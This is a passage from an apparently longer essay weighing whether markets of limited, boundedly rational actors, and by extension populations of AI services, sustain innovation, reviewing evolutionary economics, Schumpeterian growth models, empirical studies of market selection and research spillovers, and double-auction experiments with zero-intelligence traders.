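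They built these ideas into computer simulations. One of them aimed to reproduce the growth of the American economy in the first half of the twentieth century. In outline, it works like this:

1. Each firm has some machinery and a technique, which fixes how much labour and capital it needs for a unit of output.
2. It produces as much as its machinery allows. Wages depend on how many workers all the firms want together.
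3. If the firm earns a return of at least 16% on its capital, it keeps its technique.
4. If it earns less, it searches. It either tries something close to its present technique or looks at what other firms are using, and it switches only if the alternative would be more profitable at current wages.
5. Firms with good profits buy more machinery and grow, while the others shrink.

Step 3 is Simon's satisficing, since the firm doesn't look for anything better while its results are good enough. But as some firms improve and expand, they bid up wages, which lowers everyone's return, and firms that were satisfied have to start looking again. Firms with a limited goal can therefore keep starting new searches as long as their competitors keep improving and expanding. This is probably the best support for premise 2 in this part of economics.

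Simulated output per worker, wages and capital per worker grew roughly as the real figures had. Nelson and Winter concluded that economists did not need to assume that firms maximise profits to explain those figures. But they had specified beforehand which techniques existed, so the firms could only find unused techniques, not invent new ones. They had also programmed profitable firms to expand, whereas a real owner has to decide to expand.

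### The arithmetic of selection

Later evolutionary economists often describe selection with a rule from biology called *replicator dynamics*. Each firm's new market share is its old share, multiplied by its fitness and divided by the average fitness:

new share = old share × fitness / average fitness

Firms above the average grow and firms below it shrink. The average has to be weighted by market share, or the new shares won't add up to 100%.

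Suppose that firms A, B and C have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and fitnesses of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The average fitness is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 1.07. After one round, A's share is 0.5 × 1.0 / 1.07, or about 0.467. B has about 0.308 and C about 0.224. The average fitness rises to about 1.076, although no firm has improved. The table shows what happens if the firms never change.

| Rounds completed | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average fitness | Gain in the next round |
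|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 1.070 | 0.0057 |
| 1 | 46.7% | 30.8% | 22.4% | 1.076 | 0.0059 |
| 10 | 19.9% | 30.9% | 49.2% | 1.129 | 0.0054 |
| 40 | 0.2% | 4.4% | 95.4% | 1.195 | 0.0004 |

The gain in each round equals the variance of fitness divided by average fitness. Variance measures how spread out the firms are. It is the sum of their squared distances from the average, each weighted by the firm's share. At the start this gives 0.5 × 0.07² + 0.3 × 0.03² + 0.2 × 0.13² = 0.0061, and 0.0061 / 1.07 = 0.0057, which is the gain in the table. Fisher published a similar result for natural selection in 1930.

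So selection depends on differences between firms, and it eventually removes them. The gain rises slightly at first because C's growth spreads the market more evenly among unequal firms. Once C has nearly the whole market, selection has little difference left to act on. The average can't exceed 1.2 unless a new kind of firm appears or an existing one changes, and the rule includes nothing that would produce either.

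Even when a better firm arrives, selection can be slow to spread its methods. Suppose a newcomer with a fitness of 1.3 starts with 1% of the market and C has the rest. The newcomer will need 58 rounds to reach half the market. If C copied the newcomer's method, the whole market could improve at once. This is why imitation matters so much in the accounts of Alchian and of Nelson and Winter.

### What counts as fitness

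The rule applies to whatever makes a firm's share grow. A firm may grow because it makes more from the same materials, because customers like its product, or because it has the only shop in town. These are not all forms of efficiency, but many studies could not separate them because they measured output in money.

Suppose two concrete plants each use inputs worth 80. The first makes 100 cubic metres and sells them at 1.00 each, for revenue of 100. The second makes 120 and sells them at 0.80 each, for revenue of 96. The first plant looks better by revenue, but the second makes 20% more concrete from the same inputs. The first may be able to charge more because its concrete is better, or because the next plant is 80 kilometres away.

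Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, separated the two measures using American census records that gave both quantities and prices for plants making eleven simple products, including ready-mixed concrete and block ice. A cubic metre of concrete is much the same from any plant, so they could compare physical output directly.

Plants that produced more from their inputs tended to charge less, like the second plant in the example, while plants that looked productive when output was measured in money tended to charge more. Earlier studies had therefore mixed up two influences on survival, efficiency and demand, and had understated both. Demand affected which plants stayed open more than efficiency did. New plants also charged less than established ones, so measuring output in money made them look less productive than they were.

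So the market selects for profitability, and efficiency is only one contributor to it. This fits Alchian's criterion quite well. But the study could compare plants only because their goods hardly vary, so it doesn't show how markets select among products that nobody has sold before, which are the ones that matter for premise 1.

### How strongly markets select

If selection is powerful, better firms should take business from worse ones fairly quickly. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, looked for this in the accounts of 36,144 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, the UK and the US. The data covered 2000 to 2007 (2001 to 2007 for Germany) and left out firms with fewer than 20 employees. They measured productivity as value added per employee, which is revenue minus the cost of inputs other than labour, divided by the number of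 employees.

An industry's productivity can rise because its firms improve or because workers move to the more productive firms. Suppose two firms have equal numbers of workers and produce 100 and 120 units per worker, for an average of 110. A year later they produce 104 and 124, and the better firm's share of the workers has risen from 50% to 52%. The average is now 114.4. The firms' own improvement accounts for 4 of the 4.4 increase, and the movement of workers accounts for the other 0.4, or about 9%.

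In the median industry, workers moving between firms accounted for 10% of productivity growth in France, 9% in the US and 6% in the UK. The rest came from improvement inside firms. In Germany, movement between firms contributed -1%, which means that workers moved slightly towards the less productive firms. Selection was not noticeably stronger in the US and the UK than in France and Germany, despite the US and UK's reputation for freer markets.

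These percentages are based on employment, but a firm can win customers without hiring. Dosi and colleagues therefore also examined how much of the variation in sales growth between firms was related to productivity. In the median industry, productivity accounted for 14% to 19% of it, depending on the country. Other lasting differences between firms, which the data did not identify, accounted for more.

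Almost all of that 14–19% came from changes in productivity. Firms that were becoming more productive grew faster, but firms that were already highly productive had hardly any advantage. This is hard to reconcile with replicator dynamics, in which a firm keeps growing as long as it is better than the average.

One possible explanation is that official industry categories group together firms that don't compete. Fiat's small cars, Audi's saloons and Ferraris all count as cars. Ferrari could have a much higher value added per worker than Fiat without taking any of its customers, whereas if Fiat's cars became cheaper to make, Fiat could win customers from other makers of small cars. Dosi and colleagues offer this as a conjecture that finer data could test.

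The link between a firm's growth and changes in its productivity may also come partly from how productivity is measured. A firm that receives a large order will sell more that year with the same staff, so its measured productivity will rise even if its methods are no better. Dosi and colleagues checked whether past growth led to higher productivity later, and rejected that explanation, but their check doesn't rule out one order raising both measured growth and measured productivity in the same year. They accept that the likely biases would make selection look stronger than it is.

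But other features of the study could make selection look too weak. The researchers could not tell firms that had closed from firms whose records were missing, so they left out entry and exit, even though closure is the harshest kind of selection. Competition may also cause much of the improvement inside firms, because a manager who fears losing customers has a good reason to find a better method. That effect would not appear in changes in market share.

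In *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017) followed a representative group of independent American businesses founded in 2004 through their first eight years, including those that closed. The more productive businesses were more likely to survive, but productivity explained only a modest part of which ones closed. The link between productivity and growth was stronger in services, in low-technology industries, and in industries not dominated by a few firms.

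In the same study, being more profitable than other new firms had no significant effect on survival and hardly any on growth. This is a bigger problem for Nelson and Winter's model, in which profitable firms automatically invest and grow, than for Alchian, who claimed only that survivors need *some* profit. A bakery with a margin of 2% can stay open as long as one with 20%, and a new firm can run at a loss for years if its founder has savings.

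Established firms show the same pattern. Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues (2009), in *Corporate performances and market selection*, found that the more efficient of the Italian and French firms they studied stayed more profitable year after year. But efficiency and profitability were at most weakly related to growth. They infer that firms have a lot of freedom in how they behave. For example, the owner of a profitable bakery may prefer to keep just one shop.

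Under Premise 3, the market process selects firms by profit and loss. On this evidence, industries improve mostly because people inside firms learn, copy and reorganise, and a fairly small part of the improvement comes from business moving from worse firms to better ones. A population of AI services that couldn't improve or be redesigned would therefore lack the larger source of improvement.

### Whether accurate beliefs win

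Another defence of market selection is that people with accurate beliefs end up with the money, so their beliefs come to determine prices. Lawrence Blume and David Easley (2006) examined this claim in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Ann knows this, but Bob thinks it is fair. Each starts with 100 and puts all their money into a common pool on every toss, split between heads and tails in proportion to the probabilities they believe. On the first toss, Ann puts 60 on heads and 40 on tails, and Bob puts 50 on each. If the coin lands heads, they share the 200 in proportion to their stakes on heads, so Ann gets about 109 and Bob 91. If it lands tails, Ann gets about 89 and Bob 111.

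Bob will often be ahead early on, but after 100 tosses with 60 heads, Ann has 88% of the money. Their shares of the money again follow the replicator rule, where a person's fitness on each toss is the probability they gave to the side that came up.

Now suppose that Ann spends 5% of her money after every toss, while Bob spends 2%. After the same 100 tosses, Ann has about 25% of the money that is left. Bob has more because he spent less, even though he was wrong about the coin and Ann was right.

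Blume and Easley proved a general version of this for *complete* markets, in which people can trade on every possible outcome, provided the economy's total resources stay within fixed bounds. Among equally patient people, those whose beliefs are furthest from the truth lose their share of the wealth in the long run, regardless of how much risk they tolerate. If people differ in patience, a more patient person with worse beliefs can win.

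The result can fail if the market is incomplete. For example, people may be able to save only by buying shares in one company. Someone who wrongly expects those shares to do very well may therefore save more and end up richer than someone who judged them correctly.

Markets are incomplete where innovation is concerned, which is why Witt's worker couldn't insure her skill against new machines. The proof therefore gives little reason to expect that people who are right about new technology will end up with the money. It also concerns the long run, and an investor who correctly predicted electric cars in 1977 could have gone bankrupt long before they sold.

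### Profit without benefit

Even if markets always selected the most profitable firms, those firms might not do anyone else much good. William Baumol (1990), in *Entrepreneurship: Productive, Unproductive, and Destructive*, argued that enterprising people go wherever the rewards are. Some societies reward them for making useful things and others for taking what already exists. He suggested that the number of such people matters less than what the rules lead them to do.

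In ancient Rome, one of Baumol's examples, a respectable person could get rich from land, from lending, or from governing a province and taking its money, but trade and industry carried a stigma. Baumol retells a Roman story about a man who showed the emperor Tiberius an unbreakable glass. When the man said that nobody else knew how to make it, Tiberius had him beheaded so that gold would not lose its value. Baumol's modern examples include lawsuits that firms bring mainly to hold back competitors.

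Baumol picked these episodes himself, so they illustrate his idea more than they test it. In *The Allocation of Talent* (1991), Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny compared countries statistically and found that those with a larger proportion of engineering students grew faster, while those with a larger proportion of law students grew more slowly. That fits Baumol's account, but growing countries may simply need more engineers.

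A defender of markets can answer that plundering a province isn't trade, that the fault lies with rulers who let people get rich by force or favour, and that the remedy is better rules. Baumol would largely agree, since he wanted better rules. But this answer assumes that the rules stay separate from the firms, and Penrose had already pointed out that firms work to change their surroundings. China's battery policy shows how hard it can be to separate the two, since a supplier's fitness depended partly on its place on the government's approved list. The policy may also have helped build a useful industry.

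In *Phishing for Phools* (2015), George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue that if customers have a weakness that someone can exploit for profit through ordinary voluntary sales, someone eventually will. They compare this to supermarket queues. Shoppers look for the shortest queue, so no queue stays much shorter than the others, and businesses likewise don't leave an easy profit untouched for long. One of their examples is Cinnabon, which sells very sweet, high-calorie cinnamon rolls in places such as airports and shopping centres, where tired people can smell them. They think another company would have done this if Cinnabon hadn't.

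But many people like cinnamon rolls and know what is in them, so an outsider who calls the purchase a mistake needs evidence beyond his own taste. The evidence of a mistake is stronger for gyms, where many members pay a monthly fee but go so rarely that paying per visit would be cheaper. Some of these members, though, may choose the monthly fee to motivate themselves to go.

Another reply is that customers' mistakes create opportunities for honest firms. If a hotel overcharges for parking, a competitor can advertise that its parking is free. This often works, particularly with things people buy every week, because they notice when they have paid too much. A government that steps in can also make mistakes, and Akerlof and Shiller accept that politicians exploit voters' weaknesses too.

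However, Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson showed in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006) that the honest firm doesn't always win. Suppose a hotel room costs 100 a night to provide. One hotel charges 80 and makes 40 on overpriced extras from each guest who doesn't plan ahead. Half its guests don't, so it averages 20 per guest on extras and breaks even. An honest competitor charges 100 with no hidden extras, and warns everyone about the first hotel.

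A guest who hears the warning can book the first hotel's room for 80 and avoid its extra charges by bringing her own drinks and parking down the street. By warning her, the honest hotel loses her as a customer. A consumer magazine is better placed to give the warning, because it makes its money from readers rather than rooms.

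## Creative destruction

Selection acts only on firms that already exist, so a theory of innovation also has to explain who starts something new and why. Joseph Schumpeter (1883–1950), an Austrian economist who later taught at Harvard, first credited the entrepreneur and, three decades later, the research departments of large companies.

### Schumpeter's two accounts

In *The Theory of Economic Development* (1911, English translation 1934), Schumpeter began with an imaginary economy in which nothing new happens. Farmers, bakers and weavers do this year what they did last year, and their earnings just cover their costs, including their own wages. He called this the circular flow. It can expand as the population grows, but Schumpeter didn't count that as development, writing that adding mail coaches, however many, would never produce a railway.

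For Schumpeter, development begins when someone carries out a "new combination" of existing resources. He listed five kinds: a new product, a new method of production, a new market, a new source of materials, and a new way of organising an industry. Someone is an entrepreneur only while carrying out a new combination, and becomes a manager once she settles down to run the business as other people run theirs. She need not have invented anything, because Schumpeter separated inventing something from bringing it into use. Sony would therefore count as an entrepreneur for selling the lithium-ion battery, although much of the inventing had happened elsewhere.

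One of Schumpeter's illustrations was the power loom. Suppose, with invented figures, that cloth costs 10 a metre to weave by hand and sells for 10. A woman borrows from a bank, buys power looms and makes cloth for 6. While she is the only one, she can charge just under 10 and keep nearly 4 on every metre. Other people see her profit and buy looms too, until the price falls to about 6 and the profit is gone. Hand weavers who can't live on that price have to stop. The economy settles into a new circular flow with cheaper cloth. For Schumpeter, an entrepreneur's profit exists only during the change from one circular flow to the next.

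Kirzner's alert trader makes people's plans fit together better by correcting a mistake, whereas the loom owner ruins plans that already fitted together. The hand weavers had made no mistake, and there was no price gap to notice.

Schumpeter doubted that entrepreneurs mainly want the things money buys, since they often go on working long after they could afford to retire. He thought they were driven by the dream of founding a private kingdom, the will to win, and the joy of creating. These goals are open-ended, so his 1911 account counts against premise 2 of the argument from markets. But Schumpeter offered these motives as observations about character and didn't test them.

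Schumpeter's second account, in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), gives individuals a smaller part. Large companies now had research laboratories, and he thought that teams of trained specialists were turning innovation into routine work. He expected the entrepreneur to lose his function. A chemist in such a laboratory can have a narrow goal, such as finding a coating that survives 200 degrees. This laboratory is much closer to a population of AI services than anything in his first account, although somebody in the company still has to decide that it needs the coating.

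The phrase "creative destruction" comes from chapter 7 of the same book. Schumpeter complained that economists studied price competition between existing firms, when the competition that matters comes from new products and new kinds of organisation. For example, department stores, chain stores and supermarkets threatened the corner shop's existence more than other corner shops did.

Schumpeter concluded that an economy that makes the best use of its resources at every moment may do worse in the long run than one that never does, because the second may innovate more. Many economists disliked this conclusion. A firm with some protection from competition, such as a patent, may be more willing to invest in a product that could soon be out of date. Schumpeter compared such protection to a car's brakes, which let people drive faster. He offered little systematic evidence that protection encourages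 investment in this way.

### A ladder with a new leader on each rung

Schumpeter's idea remained largely descriptive for 50 years, as a column on VoxEU (2025) recounts. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt then turned it into mathematics in *A Model of Growth through Creative Destruction* (1992). In outline, their model works like this:

1. A product can have different levels of quality, like the rungs of a ladder. Each innovation moves it up one rung and improves it by a fixed proportion, such as 20%.
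2. Firms hire researchers to find the next rung. No one knows when they will succeed, but more researchers make success more likely in any given year.
3. The firm that succeeds gets a patent. It alone can sell the best version, so it charges more than its costs.
4. The patent stops others from copying the product but doesn't stop them from improving on it. When another firm reaches the next rung, customers switch and the old leader's profit ends.
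5. Firms keep adding researchers as long as the expected winnings cover the cost.

A patent is worth less if its owner is likely to lose the lead soon:

value of an innovation = yearly profit / (interest rate + replacement rate)

Suppose a patent earns $10 million a year, the interest rate is 5%, and a rival has a 10% chance of replacing the patent holder each year. The patent is worth 10 / 0.15, or about $67 million. If no rival could replace the holder, the patent would be worth 10 / 0.05, or $200 million.

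The formula values the patent at the amount of money that would earn the same average return in the bank. At 5% interest, $67 million earns $3.3 million a year. The patent brings in $10 million a year, but a 10% annual chance of losing its $67 million value costs $6.7 million a year on average, which also leaves $3.3 million.

Growth depends on how often innovations arrive and how large they are:

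growth rate = innovation rate × natural logarithm of the step size

A 20% improvement has a step size of 1.2, whose logarithm is about 0.18. We use the logarithm because improvements multiply. With a 10% chance of an innovation each year, growth is 0.10 × 0.18, or about 1.8% a year. A century would bring ten innovations on average, and ten steps of 20% make output about 6.2 times as large, as does growth of about 1.8% a year for a hundred years.

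The innovation rate depends on how much research each firm chooses to do. Suppose a research team costs $670,000 a year and has a 1% chance of success each year.

| Research teams | Chance of replacement per year | Value of a patent | Expected winnings per team per year | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | $100 million | $1,000,000 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 10% | $67 million | $670,000 | 1.8% |
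| 20 | 20% | $40 million | $400,000 | 3.6% |

With five teams, each can expect to win more than it costs, so more teams start. With twenty, each can expect to lose money, so some give up. The number settles at ten. (In the full model, profits and wages both rise with each rung, so the balance stays in the same place as the economy grows.)

The prospect of future research therefore discourages research now. Aghion and Howitt showed that this effect can stop growth entirely. If firms expect a great deal of research after the next innovation, a patent on that innovation may be worth so little that no firm tries to develop it. The innovation then never arrives, so the research expected to follow it never happens either.

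The model supports premise 2 as far as goals are concerned. Each firm only needs to want the next patent, and growth continues because every success creates a new lead for someone else to take. However, the model assumes that a further improvement is always possible. It also assumes that firms know the size of the prize and the odds of losing it, so they are hardly bounded actors, even though their goals are limited. Alchian's argument, by contrast, began with people who can't know such things.

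### Too little research, or too much

The pursuit of patents doesn't necessarily lead to the right amount of research. *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), the Nobel Prize's background paper for general readers, explains two ways the amount can be wrong in the model of Aghion and Howitt, who shared the 2025 economics prize in memory of Alfred Nobel.

One leads firms to do too little research. A leader's profit ends when a rival replaces it, but its improvement remains useful because the next product builds on it. Suppose an improvement is worth $10 million a year to society forever, and the leader collects all of that until it is replaced. At 5% interest, the improvement is worth $200 million to society but only $67 million to the leader. If the project costs $100 million, it is worth doing for society, yet no firm would pay for it. The difference in value is a spillover, a benefit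 that others receive without paying the innovator.

The other effect, which economists call "business stealing", makes research spending too high. Suppose the current leader earns $10 million a year, and a newcomer with a slightly better product could take over the market and earn $12 million. If buyers are no better off, society gains only the extra $2 million a year, because the rest is profit that the old leader used to earn. The innovation is worth $12 million / 0.15, or $80 million, to the newcomer. It is worth only $2 million / 0.05, or $40 million, to society, even if the gain lasts for ever. The newcomer would therefore be willing to spend $60 million on the research, which is $20 million more than the result is worth to society.

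In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that innovators captured about 2.2% of the total gains from innovation. When a new method cuts costs, profits rise if the innovator keeps the whole saving, and prices fall if competition passes it on to customers. Nordhaus looked for these effects in data on American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001.

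That figure combines the estimates that innovators at first kept about 7% of the gains and that this profit then fell by about 20% a year. Suppose an innovation saves 100 a year forever. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the saving is worth 1,000. The innovator's profit starts at 7 a year and shrinks, so we can value it with the patent formula, using the rate at which profit falls in place of the replacement rate. This gives 7 / (0.10 + 0.20), or about 23, which is 2.3% of the saving's value and close to Nordhaus's share.

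The estimate is rough. National data can't separate the firm that had the idea from the firms that copied it, and some of the growth in productivity came from public research. The estimate therefore doesn't measure what a typical patent holder earns. But the share would still be small even if Nordhaus were wrong by a factor of five.

Some of what innovators earn comes from their rivals, so their small share of the benefits doesn't prove that there is too little research. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen tried to measure both how much a company's research helps other companies and how much it hurts its rivals, using data on roughly 700 American companies from 1981 to 2001. They used patents to find which companies worked on similar technology, and sales to find which ones competed for the same customers.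 For example, IBM, Apple, Intel and Motorola all used similar technology, but only Apple competed closely with IBM for customers.

This let the researchers compare the effects on a company of increased research spending by its technological neighbours and by its competitors. Spending by neighbours made a company more productive and more valuable, while spending by competitors reduced its value. Companies in a promising field may all raise their spending at once, which could look like a spillover, so the researchers also used changes in American tax rules that had made research cheaper for some companies than for others.

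Spillovers were much larger than business stealing. The return on research was about 55% a year for society and 21% for the company that paid for it. Brian Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019) followed up with data into the 2010s and found an even wider gap, with a return to society about four times the private one.

These are averages, so they don't rule out waste in particular markets. A drug company that spends heavily on a near copy of a rival's best-seller may mostly be taking the rival's business. But the evidence suggests that, on average, firms left to themselves do too little research, which helps explain why public money paid for so much of the early work on batteries. AI services funded only by the profits from their own inventions would probably also leave many worthwhile projects undone.

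### Why a leader may hold back

In the simplest version of Aghion and Howitt's model, the leader does no research, so every innovation comes from an outsider. The reason comes from Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). If a leader earns 10 a year and a better product would earn 12, the leader gains only 2 by introducing it, because the new profit replaces the old. An outsider would gain the full 12. Economists now call the leader's weaker incentive the *replacement effect*.

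Arrow compared a competitive industry with a monopolist that no one could challenge. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982) that the comparison changes if an outsider might patent the new product first. Suppose the monopolist would earn 12 if it alone sold both the old product and the new one, but each firm would earn 4 if an outsider introduced the new one. The monopolist would lose 8 by letting the outsider in, while the outsider would gain 4, so the monopolist has more reason to obtain the patent.

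Mitsuru Igami's *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2017) studied hard disk makers from 1981 to 1998. When drives shrank from 5.25 inches to 3.5, established makers were slower than new ones to start selling the smaller size. Igami built a model in which each firm decides every year whether to start selling the smaller drives, and fitted it to what the firms did. Established makers had a strong motive to start before their rivals, and could introduce the new drives more cheaply than newcomers could. But they were reluctant to compete with their own older drives, and this reluctance accounted for at least 57% of the gap between them and the newcomers. That estimate depends on the model describing the firms' decisions reasonably accurately.

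But one industry in the middle of change may not be typical. In *How Destructive Is Innovation?* (2019), Daniel Garcia-Macia, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow used employment records for all private American businesses outside farming from 1983 to 2013. They reasoned that when a firm takes over a rival's product, it suddenly needs many more workers and the rival needs many fewer, while a firm that improves its own product grows more gradually. Big jumps in employment were too rare for replacement to be the main source of growth. They inferred that most growth came from established firms, and that these firms' improvements to their own products mattered more than creative destruction.

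This evidence is indirect, since the researchers observed jobs and not products, but it agrees with Dosi and colleagues' finding, from the accounts of manufacturing firms, that most productivity growth came from improvement inside firms. Both findings fit Schumpeter's 1942 account better than his first one. Neither finding shows whether the established firms would have tried to improve if no newcomer had threatened them.

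### How much competition is best

Schumpeter thought that protection from competition encourages innovation, which implies that more competition should reduce it. Arrow's argument suggests the opposite. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues proposed a way to reconcile the two views in *Competition and Innovation* (2005).

Suppose an industry has two firms. If one is ahead, it earns 10 and the other earns nothing. If they are level, their earnings depend on how hard they compete. With mild competition each earns 6, so a firm gains 4 by pulling ahead of an equal rival, and a firm that has fallen behind gains 6 by catching up. With fierce competition, level firms earn 1 each, so pulling ahead is worth 9 and catching up is worth 1. Fiercer competition therefore gives level firms more reason to innovate and gives a firm that is behind less.

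As competition increases, innovation first rises and then falls, so the curve looks like an upside-down U. When competition is mild, the firms in most industries are level with each other, because level firms are in no hurry to get ahead and laggards are keen to catch up. Some extra competition then leads to more innovation. When competition is fierce, one of the level firms soon pulls ahead, so at any moment most industries have a leader and a discouraged laggard, and adding more competition reduces innovation.

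The researchers looked for this curve in data from 1973 to 1994 on 311 London-listed companies in 17 industries. They measured innovation by American patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how small profits were relative to sales. Innovation can also change profits, so they used events that changed competition for other reasons, such as Margaret Thatcher's privatisations and the European single market. They found an inverted U, with the most innovation in industries where competition was moderate.

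Later work has cast doubt on the curve. Juan Correa (2012) re-examined the same British data in *Innovation and Competition: An Unstable Relationship* and found a break in the early 1980s, when the United States set up a specialised court for patent appeals. Before the break, more competition went with more innovation, but afterwards he found no relationship. Aamir Hashmi (2013) used American data and found that innovation fell slightly as competition increased. Correa and Carmine Ornaghi (2014) also used American data but found that innovation rose.

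Growing imports from China offered another test, because they increased competition for some manufacturers much more than for others. Bloom, Mirko Draca and Van Reenen (2016) found that the European firms most exposed to these imports patented more, while David Autor and colleagues (2020) found that exposed American firms patented less. Douglas Campbell and Karsten Mau (2021) questioned whether the European result holds when patents are counted differently.

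The reasoning behind the curve is better supported than the curve itself. In a laboratory experiment by Aghion, Stefan Bechtold and colleagues (2018), pairs of participants played firms that could pay for a better chance of moving up a rung. When the experimenters made competition fiercer, participants level with their rivals spent more on research and those behind spent less, as the theory predicts. But the experimenters fixed the rungs and the payoffs. In real industries, the effect seems to depend on how far apart the firms are, how patents work, and how researchers measure competition. No one can yet use the curve to determine how many competitors an industry should have.

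### Buying the next rung

A leader can also remove a challenger by buying it. Suppose an established drug earns its maker 10 a year. If a small company finishes developing a rival drug, each company will earn 4. The maker would lose 6 and the small company would gain only 4, so both do better if the maker buys the project for a price worth between 4 and 6 a year and shuts it down. Patients then go without the new drug and keep paying the old price.

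The American company Questcor appears to have done something like this. It was the only US seller of Acthar, a hormone drug that treats a rare form of epilepsy in babies, and it raised the price from $40 a vial in 2001 to more than $34,000. In 2013 it bought the American rights to Synacthen, a synthetic alternative already on sale in other countries, and didn't bring it to market. Regulators accused Questcor of buying the rights to keep a competitor out. In 2017 Questcor and its parent company paid $100 million to settle the case.

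In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma studied more than 16,000 drug projects. If the company that bought a project already had a drug that treated the same condition in the same way, the project was 23.4% less likely to continue in development than projects bought by other companies.

"Killer Acquisitions" estimates that between 5.3% and 7.4% of the acquisitions it studied were meant to end a rival drug project. Buyers dropped acquired projects more often when they already had a similar drug. They may have had good reasons, such as seeing sooner that a project was hopeless, but the difference appeared mainly where the buyer had few competitors and a long time left on its own patent, and so had the most to lose. Deals between companies with similar drugs were also unusually common just below the size at which companies must notify the competition authorities.

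Small companies often start projects in the hope of selling them, so a ban on such purchases could lead to fewer new drugs. The study doesn't measure this drawback. A narrower rule could allow a small company to sell to anyone except a maker of a competing drug. The company would still get paid, though often less, because the competing maker may be willing to pay the most.

The prospect of monopoly profit motivates innovators, but they can later use that profit to block the next ones. Aghion has come to treat this as a central tension in the theory, and he discusses it in his Nobel lecture, *The Economics of Creative Destruction* (2025). In the 1992 model, a leader waits for someone to replace it, but a real leader can buy the challenger or, as Penrose observed, lobby the government.

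### Why growth took so long to start

The other half of the 2025 prize went to the economic historian Joel Mokyr, whose work deals with conditions assumed in Aghion and Howitt's model. Incomes in Britain and Sweden have grown by about 1.5% a year over the past 200 years, and the Nobel Prize background paper contrasts this steady growth with the turnover among individual firms. In the United States, more than a tenth of companies close every year and about as many start. Not all of this turnover is creative destruction, since a bakery may close because the baker has retired.

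Before that, there was hardly any growth. Boppart and Hémous (2026) report in *Nobel Prize* that income per person in Western Europe in the 1600s was almost the same as in the Roman Empire. Between 1300 and 1700, Britain and Sweden gained the printing press and other important inventions, but their incomes barely grew over the long run.

Mokyr's explanation starts with the difference between knowing *that* something works, as in a recipe, and knowing *why* it works, as in a scientific theory. Before the Industrial Revolution, craftsmen mostly had the first kind of knowledge and natural philosophers the second, and they rarely learned from each other. Someone who doesn't know why a method works can't easily tell what to try next, and may waste years on something impossible, such as a perpetual motion machine. In the 19th century, the Hungarian doctor Ignaz Semmelweis found that fewer mothers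 died after childbirth if doctors washed their hands, but he couldn't explain why. The background paper suggests that an explanation might have won people over sooner.

From the 17th century onwards, careful measurement and repeatable experiments helped connect the two. Engineers improved the steam engine using new findings about air pressure and vacuums. Mokyr also thinks Britain was first because it had many skilled craftsmen who could turn a design into a working product, and because Parliament gave people who stood to lose from new technology a place to reach compromises instead of blocking it.

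Mokyr's account is hard to test, because the Industrial Revolution happened only once and Britain differed from its neighbours in many other ways. But whatever the explanation, the long stagnation before it is a problem for the argument from markets. Premise 1 is true only of roughly the last two centuries. Rome and medieval Europe also had buyers, sellers, profits and losses, and people there knew different things, tried different methods and copied each other's successes. Premise 3 attributes sustained innovation to much the same features, so it must leave something out. If Mokyr is right, one missing part is a body of explanations that anyone can build on. Scientists produced many of these explanations without selling them.

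## How much the participants must know and want

Premise 2 of the argument from markets is that the participants know little and have limited goals. Economists have tested the claim about knowledge in laboratory markets, first with people who knew almost nothing about each other and later with computer programs that had even less information. No one has run a comparable test of the claim about goals, so it depends more on reasoning and history.

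### A number on a card

In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962), Vernon Smith had students trade in a double auction, where buyers call out bids, sellers call out asking prices, and anyone can accept an offer at any time. Stock exchanges work in much the same way.

Each student held a card with a private limit, which was the most a buyer could pay or the least a seller could accept for one unit of an imaginary good. A buyer with $2.50 on his card might open by shouting "Buy at $1.00." Two students who agreed on a price dropped out until the next round. After five to ten minutes Smith closed the market and opened it again with the same cards, so the students could use what they had learned.

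In the first test, 11 buyers and 11 sellers held cards running from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. Supply meets demand at $2.00, where six buyers and six sellers can trade without loss. Smith points out that every buyer could instead have traded with the seller who held the same number, making 11 trades with no gain for anyone. In the first round the students made five trades, at an average of $1.80. In the fifth they made six, at an average of $2.03, and no one who would have been priced out at $2.00 traded. Their gains in that round totaled $7.50, the most the cards allowed.

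The trading rules affected prices. In another test only sellers could quote prices, and the predicted price was $2.25. The first buyers paid up to $2.80 and then watched others pay $2.00. After that they refused high offers, and prices stayed below $2.25 until Smith let buyers quote prices too.

These students knew very little about the market, but they could still bargain, remember and learn. Smith's results don't separate the effect of these abilities from the effect of the market's rules.

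### Traders that bid at random

In *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, Sunder (2022) recounts how he and Dhananjay Gode came to separate the two. After the 1987 stock market crash, which many people blamed on computer trading, Sunder taught a course on the subject at Carnegie Mellon University. His students traded by hand and then wrote programs to trade for them. They found the programming hard and asked their teachers to enter a program too.

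Gode and Sunder wrote a trading program in a single line of code. Sellers' programs asked a random price between their cost and $200, and buyers' programs bid a random price between zero and the good's value to the buyer. The programs had no memory and didn't learn. In a market of twelve of them, prices moved around more than they had among the students, but still came close to the predicted range of $82 to $86. The programs also achieved about 99% of the possible gains from trade, about the same as the students. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for mistakes in their software and found several, but none that changed the result. They published it in 1993, calling the programs "zero-intelligence" traders.

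In the earlier example of a market for three bicycles, the sellers have limits of 10, 20 and 30, and the buyers have limits of 35, 25 and 15. Their combined gain is largest, at 30, when the buyers with limits of 35 and 25 buy from the sellers with limits of 10 and 20.

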